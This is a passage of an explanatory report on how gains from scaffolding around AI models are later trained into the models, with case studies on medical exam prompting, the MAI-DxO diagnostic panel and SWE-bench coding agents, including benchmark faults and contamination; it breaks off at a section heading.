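# How long AI capability levels stay state of the art when scaffolding gains are trained into models

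## What scaffolding is, how its gains enter training, and what it means for a level to last

Scaffolding is software that engineers build around a trained model to improve its performance without changing the model. It can be as simple as an instruction to reason in steps, or as complex as a system in which several models plan, write and test a computer program for hours. A model often scores far higher with a scaffold than alone. Developers then train later models to do some of that work without the scaffold, and the former record becomes the normal starting point. How long a level of performance stays the best available depends partly on how quickly this happens.

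### Models, benchmarks and scaffolds

A large language model is a program that developers train on huge amounts of text until it can answer questions, translate or write code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field whose first author is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples while an automatic procedure adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly parts of its network affect one another. Post-training refines the model by fine-tuning it on selected examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Many recent models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they answer.

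A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. SWE-bench Verified, a common one in this field, consists of real bug reports from Python projects. A solution passes if it makes the failing software tests succeed and breaks none of the others.

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a scaffold as the system that lets a model act as an agent by processing inputs, managing tool calls and returning results. A score for "an agent" therefore measures the model and scaffold together. Engineers also call a scaffold a "harness" or "wrapper", though "harness" can also mean the software that runs the test. The term usually excludes fine-tuning because fine-tuning changes the model's internals, according to the introductory site AISafety.info.

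A bare model runs with no scaffold or a minimal one, such as a plain loop with command-line access. Its own chain of thought counts as part of the model, though this is partly a convention. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) listed long chains of thought alongside scaffolding as "inference-time enhancements", techniques that improve a system after training without changing the model. But developers now train models to produce such reasoning.

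The oldest scaffolds are prompting methods, such as giving the model worked examples or telling it to think step by step. These draw out what a model can already do. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, notes that prompting cannot supply missing knowledge or keep track of a changing situation. Tools help with both. The scaffold passes the model's request to a web browser, calculator or database and returns the result. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, gives the example of a model that looks up the weather before advising on what to pack.

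Another approach is to ask the model the same question many times and choose an answer by majority vote or with a separate scoring program. A verification loop generates an answer, checks it, and returns any faults to the model for another try. Scaffolds can also divide the work among several models, or copies of one model, so that one proposes an answer and another criticises it.

Real systems mix these. In 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described a scaffold with a planner, a generator that writes the code, and an evaluator that clicks through the running program looking for bugs. Given a one-sentence request for a video game maker, the model without the scaffold built an application whose game did not respond to the controls. The version built with the scaffold was playable and cost more than 20 times as much.

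Scaffolding can also make up for a model's smaller size. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), automatically built scaffolds raised the average accuracy of the small model GPT-5.4-mini across four benchmarks from 0.488 to 0.763 in 57 runs. With the best scaffold, it beat the larger GPT-5.4 without a scaffold on all four. GPT-5.4-mini came closest to a perfect score where the test had an explicit reasoning shortcut that code could exploit, so the size of the gain depends partly on the choice of tests.

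### How a scaffold's gain gets into the weights

Absorption here means training a model to do unaided what it used to do with a scaffold. The most direct way is imitation, in which a developer runs the model inside the scaffold, keeps the successful runs and fine-tunes a model on the transcripts. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) joined the separate calls of a scaffold for competition mathematics into one long text and trained the same small model to reproduce it in a single pass. The trained model recovered only part of the scaffold's gain. *SkillCore* (2026) applies imitation to "skills", which are written procedures that a scaffold gives a model. It removes the scaffolding from recorded runs before fine-tuning, so that the model practises the procedure without the written guide.

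This is a form of distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art, because the teacher is usually a stronger model. A scaffold loosens that limit, because a model scores higher inside a good scaffold than it does alone and can therefore serve as its own teacher.

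The principle predates language models. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, trace it to Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 and to Google's AlphaGo Zero, which trained a network on the results of its own slow search for the next move. They also give a strict definition. Write h_θ for a model with weights θ, and P(h_θ) for a procedure that may call that model many times. New weights θ′ internalise the procedure if

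h_θ′(x) = P(h_θ)(x) for every input x,

and the new model computes the answer faster than the procedure did. Commercial absorption is looser on both counts. Nobody checks that the outputs agree on every input, only that the scores are similar, and the later model often differs in size, data and design as well as in its weights. Even under controlled conditions Tsilivis and colleagues find a price, since the faster model tends to do worse on unfamiliar inputs.

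Reinforcement learning on checkable answers doesn't need scaffolded transcripts. The model attempts a problem many times, an automatic check marks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If checking steps or backing out of dead ends helps the model reach right answers, training strengthens those habits, whether or not anyone first built a scaffold to impose them. Guo and colleagues cite the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as a case where developers trained reasoning and verification into the model instead of prompting for them.

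A scaffold can still help with training. *SkillScaffold* (2026) first lets a model try each task unaided and supplies a written skill mostly where all those attempts fail. The experimenters then retested later versions of the model, without the skills, on training tasks where the skills had helped early on. Unaided success rose by 65.0 percentage points on ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory, and by 16.6 to 29.6 points on three other benchmarks, though the margin of error for one of these, WebShop, included zero. Because these were training tasks chosen for the model's early need for help, further practice alone would probably have produced some of the rise.

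The last route is to train a model inside the scaffold it will be sold with. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model trained by reinforcement learning in the same scaffold that customers use, with equivalent tools. One job that passed from the scaffold to the model was summarising. When a long task overflows the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, scaffolds commonly prompt the model for a summary and continue from it. Cursor made the summaries part of each training run and applied the final reward to every word the model had produced, including the summaries, so training reinforced summaries that kept the important information and discouraged those that lost it. According to Cursor, the trained summaries led to fewer errors than prompted ones and used far fewer tokens, the fragments of words in which models read and write. Cognition,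 another coding company, trained its SWE-1.5 model in a similar way inside its own scaffold, Cascade.

Much of the scaffolding remains even after its gains are trained into a model, because a model that plans and checks its own work still needs something to run its commands, store its files and limit what it can access. Guo and colleagues describe the change as a new division of labour between model and scaffold.

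### Three ways to time the same result

A capability level is a stated score on a stated test, at a stated cost where cost matters. How long it lasts can mean three things. Time at the top is how long a result stands before any system beats it. Absorption time is how long it takes for a later bare model to match a scaffolded result. Catch-up time is how long it takes a following group, such as the makers of open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download), to reach a level the leader has reached.

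An invented history of one result shows them coming apart:

| Month | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | A model in a verification loop sets a record of 60%; bare, it scores 40% |
| 3 | A rival's model, in a different scaffold, scores 63% |
| 10 | The first developer's new model scores 62% bare |
| 14 | An open-weight model in a scaffold reaches 60% |

The record stood for three months. Its absorption time was ten months and its catch-up time was fourteen. A reader told that the result "lasted three months" might conclude that bare models had matched it by then, but they took another seven months.

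The durations are partly linked. A bare model that beats the record also ends the record's time at the top, so time at the top cannot exceed absorption time unless a bare model only ties the record. Catch-up can come before or after absorption. For example, an open-weight model in a clever scaffold might have reached 60% in month seven. Catch-up figures also depend on the measure used and on whether the follower may use a scaffold. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, put the gap between open and proprietary models at four to eight months, citing outside data.

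A model that is overtaken in any of these senses keeps its capability. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* announced a coding model that scored 77.9% on SWE-bench Verified and replaced a predecessor at 73.7% as the default in Codex, the company's coding product. The older model could still fix as many bugs, but it was no longer the default and users had lost most of their reason to choose it. Anthropic's guide describes the same change within a development team, where a test that once showed whether an agent could do something at all "graduates" into a routine check that it still can.

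### Telling absorption from general progress

The first test of absorption is whether a later model without the scaffold matches an earlier model with it. A match alone is weak evidence, because a larger model with better data might have reached the same level even if nobody had built the scaffold. The second test is whether the same scaffold adds less to the new model than it did to the old one. The third is whether there is evidence that the new model was trained for the behaviour the scaffold produced.

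Suppose the new model in the invented history scores 66% in the old verification loop.

| | Bare | Scaffolded | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 60% | 20 | 0.81 |
| New model | 62% | 66% | 4 | 0.17 |

The new model passes the first test, scoring 62% without the scaffold against the old model's 60% with it. The scaffold's gain has also dropped from 20 percentage points to 4, but comparing gains in points can mislead because a model that already scores 90% can gain at most 10. Log-odds have no such ceiling. They are the natural logarithm of the success rate p divided by the failure rate, or ln(p / (1 − p)). The scaffold raises the old model's log-odds from ln(0.40/0.60) = −0.41 to ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41, a gain of 0.81 before rounding. It raises the new model's from 0.49 to 0.66, a gain of 0.17.

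Percentage points and log-odds diverge as scores approach 100%. A move from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of the failures, while a move from 90% to 95% removes half of them. Both are gains of five points, but the first is 0.20 in log-odds and the second is 0.75. If the new model had scored 90% bare and 95% scaffolded, the drop in the scaffold's gain from 20 points to 5 would have looked like absorption, even though the scaffold was helping nearly as much as before. In the original example, the decline is real. The scaffold multiplied the old model's odds of success by 2.25, and the same multiplier would have raised the new model from 62% to about 79%. If it had scored 79%, the sensible reading would be general progress, with the scaffold's contribution intact.

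Some distortion remains even in log-odds if a benchmark contains broken tasks that nobody can pass, because its true ceiling is then below 100%. Scores also vary by chance. With 500 tasks, each score near 62% has a standard error of about two points, so a four-point gain is not far from noise.

Real scaffolds sometimes add less to better models. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that on SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands, an elaborate scaffold, beat a minimal one by 13.60 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.47 with a stronger model. The Anthropic engineer saw something similar with individual parts of a scaffold. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as its context window filled, so the scaffold had to clear the window and restart the model from written notes. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so the engineer removed the resets. With Opus 4.6, the engineer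 also stopped dividing the work into one-feature sprints, but kept the planner and the evaluator because both still helped. This was one developer's judgement, based on removing parts and looking at the results, but it shows that a better model can make one part of a scaffold unnecessary while other parts remain useful.

The pattern is far from universal. Hu and colleagues found that complex scaffolds could help stronger models more on more open-ended programming tasks. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested the expectation that better models depend less on their scaffold, using a benchmark of questions for general-purpose assistants. Among Anthropic's models, the scaffold instead made a bigger difference for better models at the harder level. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) reviews such comparisons and calls the relation to model size contested. A scaffold that takes skill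 to use may help only once a model is good enough, and in that case a rising gain is weak evidence of whether training has taken over some other part of the work.

Evidence about the aim of training is the hardest to get because developers publish little about how they build their leading models, though they sometimes say what they trained for. OpenAI called GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max its first model "natively trained" to work across several context windows through compaction, the pruning of its own history. This establishes the aim of the training but not the size of its effect. Cursor's account of trained summaries is better evidence because it explains how training rewarded the behaviour and compares the result with the prompted version it replaced.

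## Medical exam questions: from elaborate prompts to reasoning models

The earliest well-documented case of absorption in language models comes from medical exams. In 2023 a group at Microsoft set a record with an elaborate prompting scaffold for OpenAI's GPT-4. A year later the same group tested a model that made most of the scaffold unnecessary. The main benchmark was MedQA, whose US section has 1,273 four-option multiple-choice questions in the style of the US Medical Licensing Exam.

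### Chain-of-thought prompting

The scaffold relied on an older technique. In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google reported that large models solved far more school maths problems when the examples in the prompt showed the working as well as the answer. Google's PaLM model improved from 18% to 57% on one set of word problems. A few months later Takeshi Kojima and colleagues got a similar effect without examples by adding "Let's think step by step".

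A language model writes one token at a time and spends about the same amount of computation on each. If the first token has to be the answer, the model must do all the work in one step. Writing out its reasoning first gives it more steps, and each step can use what the model has already written.

### Medprompt

Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, asked whether prompting alone could take GPT-4 past Med-PaLM 2, which Google had fine-tuned on medical questions. In the preparation stage of their scaffold, Medprompt, GPT-4 writes out its reasoning and an answer to each question in a training set. Medprompt discards the questions GPT-4 got wrong, since the reasoning behind a wrong answer is suspect. It stores each remaining question with its reasoning and an embedding of the question, which is a list of numbers that places texts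 of similar meaning close together.

When a test question comes in, the scaffold computes its embedding v and picks the five stored questions whose embeddings w are nearest, measuring distance as

1 − (v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖),

which is zero when the two embeddings point in the same direction. Those five questions go into the prompt with GPT-4's own reasoning attached, followed by the test question. GPT-4 then answers five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer wins. The shuffling matters because GPT-4 slightly favours some positions over others. A habit of picking option B lands on different answers in different runs, so those votes scatter, while votes that come from the medical content stay together.

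GPT-4 with Medprompt scored 90.2% on MedQA, the first result above 90%. Med-PaLM 2 had scored 86.5% using up to 44 model calls per question. GPT-4 with five fixed examples and no written reasoning had scored 81.4%. Increasing Medprompt to 20 examples and 11 votes raised its score to 90.6%.

The 8.8-point gain over plain GPT-4 slightly overstates Medprompt's contribution, because the 81.4% dates from GPT-4's original release in March 2023, while Medprompt ran on GPT-4 Turbo, which came out that November. Adding the parts one at a time gives a better idea of what each contributed. The written reasoning added 3.4 points, and the examples and the shuffled voting added 2.2 each, though these figures depend on the order in which the experimenters added the parts. Overfitting is less of a worry, because the group hid a fifth of each dataset until the prompts were final, and Medprompt did slightly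 better on the hidden questions (91.3% on average across nine datasets) than on the rest (90.6%).

In a side experiment with five fixed examples and no voting, GPT-4 scored 83.8% when clinicians had written the reasoning in the examples and 86.9% when GPT-4 had written it. This mattered for what came next because it meant a model could write useful reasoning without experts, in any quantity, and a list of correct answers was enough to filter it.

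### How training took over the reasoning

The Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), a training method that Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022, already used the same filter. It updates a model's weights by fine-tuning the model on its own reasoning when that reasoning led to the right answer, whereas Medprompt adds such reasoning to the prompt for the next question.

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. The company said it used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason before answering, and that the model learned in the process to split hard steps into easier ones, correct its mistakes, and try another approach when one wasn't working. OpenAI didn't publish the details of the training method, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users. The research group Epoch AI's index of general capability has risen faster since 2024.

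A recipe came in January 2025 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in its report on DeepSeek-R1. The most revealing experiment in it was a trial model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek took a model fresh from pre-training and gave it no worked examples at all. For each maths or programming problem the model wrote a group of attempts. A program then checked whether each final answer was right, and whether the attempt kept its reasoning and its answer in separate marked sections. If r₁ to rₙ are the rewards for the group, attempt i gets a score of

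Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where std is the standard deviation. Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if its score is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose 4 attempts out of 16 are correct and earn 1, and the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every score is zero and the problem teaches the model nothing.

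Over the course of training, R1-Zero's attempts grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands and the model began to go back over its own steps, although this reward has no term for length, checking or changing an answer. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. R1-Zero's writing was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so for the released R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model on a few thousand tidy worked solutions, then alternated further rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

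"Let's think step by step" works by making a worked solution more likely than a quick answer. A model like R1 is already likely to write out a worked solution, so the instruction adds little. Voting can still help because it compares answers from separate runs, which a model can't do within a single run. When DeepSeek took the majority answer from 64 runs of R1-Zero, the AIME score rose from 71.0% to 86.7%.

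### o1-preview against Medprompt

Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024), in *From Medprompt to o1*, found that o1-preview scored 96.0% on MedQA with a simple prompt and no examples. On eight of nine medical tests, o1-preview without Medprompt beat GPT-4 Turbo with it. Results for four of the nine appear below, along with those of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is newer than GPT-4 Turbo but lacks o1-preview's reasoning training.

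| Test | GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt | GPT-4o, bare | o1-preview, bare |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 90.2% | 84.4% | 96.0% |
| JMLE-2024 (Japanese licensing exam) | 92.7% | 92.7% | 98.2% |
| MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 79.1% | 76.4% | 83.9% |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | 95.8% | 89.1% | 93.6% |

The Japanese exam took place in February 2024, after o1-preview's training data ended, so the model can't have memorised its 275 questions.

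Medprompt appeared on 28 November 2023, so the absorption time on MedQA was about nine and a half months. Medprompt's record lasted only five months, until Google's Med-Gemini, a model with medical fine-tuning and a web search tool, scored 91.1% in April 2024.

o1-preview easily passes the first test of absorption, which is whether a later bare model matches the scaffolded one. The GPT-4o column helps separate the effect of reasoning training from general progress. On MedQA, GPT-4o was better than the original GPT-4 but still about six points short of Medprompt, so general progress had closed only part of the gap. On the Japanese exam, bare GPT-4o matched Medprompt without any special training in reasoning.

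The second test is whether the scaffold adds less to the new model. Medprompt still raised GPT-4o's score from 84.4% to roughly 92%, a gain of 0.75 in log-odds, compared with a gain of 0.90 for GPT-4, which scored 78.9% with no examples. Only some parts of the scaffold helped o1-preview. Five worked examples in the prompt, which had helped GPT-4, significantly lowered o1-preview's MedQA score, and on the other benchmarks examples were neutral or harmful on average. Describing the task in more detail helped slightly, and voting over several runs with shuffled answer options raised the score on every benchmark.

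A ceiling effect explains some of this. At 96.0%, o1-preview got only about 51 MedQA questions wrong, and Google researchers had found that some of the questions have wrong answer keys, missing information or ambiguous wording. But a ceiling can only shrink a gain towards zero, so the drop in score with worked examples is better evidence that training had changed how the model works. DeepSeek also found that examples made R1 perform worse, and advised users to leave them out.

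The third test is evidence about the aim of training, which is unusually clear here for a commercial model. OpenAI said it had trained o1 to reason step by step, and its user guide advised against prompting the model to do so. Step-by-step reasoning accounted for the largest single part of Medprompt's gain. The voting, which added about 2 points to GPT-4's score, stayed outside the model.

Bare o1-preview was both more accurate on MedQA and cheaper to run than GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt, but GPT-4o with Medprompt was cheaper still. To answer the whole test, GPT-4o with a few examples cost about $5 and scored 88%, GPT-4o with Medprompt cost about $50 and scored 92%, and five votes from o1-preview cost about $500 and scored 96%. By division, one vote from o1-preview would cost around $100. If the capability level is defined as 92% on MedQA for $50, o1-preview had not reached it, and in late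 2024 GPT-4o with Medprompt was still the sensible choice for anyone who needed no higher accuracy.

### What the instruction still adds

Prompts could still change how much o1-preview reasoned. Nori and colleagues told it in one prompt that the user faced an emergency and needed a fast answer, and in another that there was no rush. The model used many more reasoning tokens with the second prompt, and accuracy tended to rise with token use. OpenAI later added a setting that let developers choose the level of reasoning effort directly in its reasoning models.

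Simply telling a model to think step by step does much less. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, published in June 2025 by Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, tested the instruction on graduate-level science questions, asking each one 25 times to average out chance. OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini gained about three points from it, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about three. Their answers also took 20–80% longer. Models without reasoning training generally gained more, though the instruction sometimes led them into errors on questions they would otherwise have got right. It made little difference to the many recent ones that already wrote out their steps unasked. Developers had evidently begun to train the habit into ordinary chat models as well.

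### MAI-DxO: a scaffold that still helped

Exam questions present all the relevant facts at once, but a doctor has to gather them, and each test costs money. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a benchmark of that process. The model starts with two or three sentences about a patient, and can then question the patient, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second model, which has the full case file, reveals a finding only when the first one asks for it, and makes up plausible results for tests that the published case doesn't mention. A third model marks the final diagnosis, and the benchmark estimates the cost of the tests from a price list.

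The Microsoft group's scaffold for this task, MAI-DxO, makes one model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding. Another picks the tests that best distinguish between them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth looks for cheaper ways to get the same information, and a fifth checks the panel's consistency and the names of the tests. The panel debates, then chooses its next action.

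Without MAI-DxO, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 already diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly, at an average of $7,850 a case. With MAI-DxO it got 81.9% at $4,735. The gain in accuracy was ten extra cases out of 304, which was not statistically significant, but the saving was. A version that ran several panels in parallel and combined their conclusions reached 85.5% at $7,184, and that gain was significant. Combining independent runs still improved accuracy after the model had learned to reason, as it did with Medprompt and o1-preview.

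*Science* published a later version of the study in October 2026, and Microsoft AI announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, the system diagnosed 83.2% of the 304 cases correctly, against 36.1% for general physicians who could consult reference works. Specialists who would normally handle such cases did not take part. The relevant comparison for absorption is between the same model with and without the panel. Inc. Russia reported those scores for three of the newer models; the o3 row comes from the 2025 study.

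| Model | Bare | With MAI-DxO | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 78.6% | 81.9% | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | about 83% | about 4 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | almost 87% | about 15 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | almost 69% | about 22 | 0.9 |

A newer model can gain more from a scaffold than its predecessor did. The table's results through GPT-5 resemble the Medprompt results, with a big gain for a weak model and a small one for strong models. But GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, did worse than GPT-5 when each worked alone and better when each used the panel. In log-odds, it gained about as much as the much weaker Gemini model.

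The panel may have helped models that had already learned to reason partly because the bare models never got the same instructions. In the 2025 study, the bare models were instructed to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, with no mention of money, while one of the panel's five roles was to save money. Some of the saving on o3 may therefore come from simply mentioning the price. A fairer comparison for MAI-DxO would be a bare model given a paragraph of advice about considering costs and rethinking its conclusions. Nori and colleagues similarly suggest that, with a short prompt, a model may fall back on default behavior that post-training gave it for general use, and that the panel overrides this behavior. That could also explain why GPT-5.5 scored below GPT-5, if its default behavior suited this task less well.

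But the transcripts also show errors that training on exam-style questions would do little to correct. One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. Bare o3 decided early that the cause was a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel listed exposure to poisons inside the hospital in its first round, asked the patient about hand sanitiser, and confirmed the diagnosis with a targeted test, at a total cost of $795. Published training recipes such as DeepSeek's reward a correct final answer to a problem that arrives complete, so they give a model no practice in deciding which information to pay for next.

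The panel made almost no difference on a second set of 325 more typical emergency department cases. GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without it, at similar cost, and GPT-5 showed no clear improvement either. According to Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica*, Microsoft's explanation is that gains shrink as scores approach the maximum possible. That may be right for GPT-5.5, but it is less convincing for the system's published score of 80.3% on these cases, since GPT-5.5 scored about 85%. Perhaps ordinary cases offer fewer chances to fix on the wrong diagnosis, so a devil's advocate helps less.

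By the time of the *Science* study, models had not yet absorbed the panel's gains on the hard cases. GPT-5.5 came out ten months after the first version of the MAI-DxO study, slightly longer than o1-preview took to overtake Medprompt. On its own it scored 72%, still well below the 81.9% that o3 had reached with the panel. Nothing about the task rules out training these gains into a model, though. The benchmark grades the diagnosis and totals the cost for every case, so a developer with enough cases could reward a model for accurate diagnoses and low costs.

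## Software agents: the gap between the best scaffold and a minimal one

Fixing bugs is easier to train for than diagnosing patients because software projects usually have automatic tests, which can mark thousands of attempts without an engineer's review. By 2025, AI companies were spending heavily on training models for this kind of work. If training quickly replaces scaffolding in any field, it should do so in software. Researchers have usually compared elaborate scaffolds with very plain ones on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports, but faults in the benchmark now make some of those comparisons hard to interpret.

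### How an agent works on a task

SWE-bench appeared in 2023 with 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each task starts from a resolved issue, meaning a bug report or feature request, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model gets the issue's text and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code without seeing the tests used to grade its changes.

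In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and kept 500 that seemed fair as SWE-bench Verified. Almost half of the 500 come from one project, the web framework Django. Most of the 500 would take a human engineer less than an hour, according to Epoch AI's review of the benchmark.

A scaffold for these tasks can be very simple. The one in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* is a loop in which the model takes one action, such as running a terminal command or editing a file, sees the result and chooses the next action. Engineers call this pattern ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting". In a typical run, the model searches for the relevant file, reproduces the bug, edits the code and checks whether the bug is gone. More elaborate scaffolds may write several candidate fixes, run tests on each and have another copy of the model choose between them.

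### The AI Security Institute's series

In a report covering models released up to October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute compared how the strongest model at each point in time performed on SWE-bench in a simple ReAct agent and with the best scaffold built for it outside the institute. The model consistently did better with the scaffold, and the gap was widest in late 2024, when scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40%.

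That figure seems to be a relative increase, although the institute's text doesn't give the two scores behind it. If the simple agent solved 40% of the tasks, for example, the best scaffold would have solved about 56%, a lead of 16 points. A lead of 40 points is hard to believe. The record on SWE-bench Verified was still 74.9% in the summer of 2025, so the best simple agent of late 2024 would have had to score below 35%.

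The institute also found that even the newest and strongest models, run in the simple agent, had not matched the best scaffolded system of the previous generation. On this benchmark, models therefore took more than one generation to absorb the gains from scaffolding. On medical exam questions, o1-preview overtook Medprompt in under ten months.

The comparison is somewhat biased toward the scaffolds. The upper line takes the best of many outside entries, whose builders could tune them to a public benchmark, while the lower line uses one general design. The highest of many scores is also partly due to luck. Even so, luck alone is unlikely to explain a lead that lasts for generations of models.

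In its latest tests the institute saw signs that the two lines were converging, but it did not settle on a cause. Scaffolds may be losing their value as models improve, as would happen if scaffolding gains were being trained into the models. The benchmark may be running out of tasks that could separate the two lines. Or scaffold builders may be behind because they need time to adapt to each new model, while the simple agent benefits on the day of release.

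These explanations lead to different predictions. If the gap is small because of the benchmark, it should reopen on a harder one. If it is small because scaffold builders are behind, it should reopen on the same benchmark a few months later. If models have been trained to do what the scaffolds did, it should stay small in both cases.

### From SWE-agent to a hundred lines of code

The team behind SWE-bench also builds scaffolds, and these have become much simpler. SWE-agent, released in March 2024, gave the model special commands for finding its way around a project, editing files and running code. It solved 12.47% of the full SWE-bench benchmark. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) cites SWE-agent as evidence that the choice of commands and feedback can make a real difference to performance.

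In July 2025 the team released mini-SWE-agent, which drops the special commands. It reads a terminal command from the model's output, runs it, returns the result and repeats. The agent's core is about 100 lines of Python, although the programmer Willison (2026) put the whole package at about 9,000 lines in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*.

| Date | Scaffold and model | Benchmark | Score |
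|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | SWE-agent | full SWE-bench | 12.47% |
| July 2025 | mini-SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | Verified | 65% |
| Late 2025 | mini-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | Verified | 74% |
| February 2026 | mini-SWE-agent, Claude Opus 4.5 | Verified | 76.8% |

The team's explanation is that models absorbed, through training, what scaffolds used to provide. In 2024 developers had optimised their models for conversation, so the models needed a lot of scaffolding to act as programmers. A year later developers were training models to act as programmers from the start.

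The rise from 12.47% to 65% can't be credited to any one cause, because the model, the scaffold and the set of tasks all changed. A more useful comparison is between mini-SWE-agent and the best result of the same period. When mini-SWE-agent scored 65% with Sonnet 4, Anthropic had reported about 70% for that model in its own unpublished scaffold, a difference of 0.23 in log-odds. In February 2026 the record was 80.9% and mini-SWE-agent's best score was 76.8%, a difference of 0.25. Both gaps are small and close to the noise for 500 tasks, and there is no sign that the gap narrowed between the two dates. If models absorbed most of the elaborate scaffolds' advantage, they had done so by mid-2025. The comparison by Hu and colleagues fits this timing, since OpenHands had a much bigger lead over a minimal scaffold with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, than with a stronger model.

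The simple scaffold has since become a standard measuring tool. SWE-bench's official site now shows mini-SWE-agent results as the default view of the Verified leaderboard. *DeepSWE*, a newer benchmark of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages, used mini-SWE-agent for every score on its leaderboard. Not all developers use it in their own announcements. According to LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, in October 2026 Google tested Gemini 4 Argon on DeepSWE with mini-SWE-agent, while the Chinese company Moonshot tested Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. Using one plain scaffold makes models easier to compare, but such a leaderboard can't show how much a better scaffold would add.

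### Broken tests and leaked answers

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. It had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. The most common fault was a test that required details missing from the issue. In one task from the code-checking tool Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the issue, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails. Other tests checked for extra changes that the original programmer had made alongside the fix.

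An estimated 82 of the 500 tasks have serious faults. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%, so a record of 80.9% leaves little room for improvement. If the highest achievable score is c, the odds of success on the fair tasks are s / (c − s), where s is the actual score. With c at 83.6%, the gap between mini-SWE-agent and the best result grows from about 0.4 in log-odds in July 2025 to about 1.0 in February 2026. By this measure, the best systems increased their lead over the simple scaffold, even though the raw scores were only four or five points apart at both dates.

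The calculation assumes that nobody solves the faulty tasks, but OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter named `edit_only`. The model's chain of thought showed that it got this name from the release notes of a later version of Django. This is an example of contamination, where material from the test gets into the training data.

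To find out how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could recite parts of some tasks or their solutions, and Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

Contamination can produce the same scores as absorption. A model that has memorized a fix doesn't need a scaffold to find it, so its bare score rises and the scaffold's gain shrinks. The model then passes the first two tests of absorption without having learned to plan or check its work. Contamination could partly explain the signs of convergence that the AI Security Institute saw.

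A model's score with a minimal scaffold can also rise because the scaffold improves. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its simple scaffold along with the task environment and token limits, and scores rose significantly. Anyone comparing its results from before and after the upgrade would credit the models with progress that came from the test set-up.

A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, may reject code that passes a benchmark's tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reported in March 2026 that four maintainers had reviewed AI-written solutions to SWE-bench issues from three projects and would have rejected many that passed the tests. A scaffold that tidied code or checked it against a project's conventions might have made some of those solutions acceptable without changing the benchmark score.

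### Claude Code and Codex against plain scaffolds

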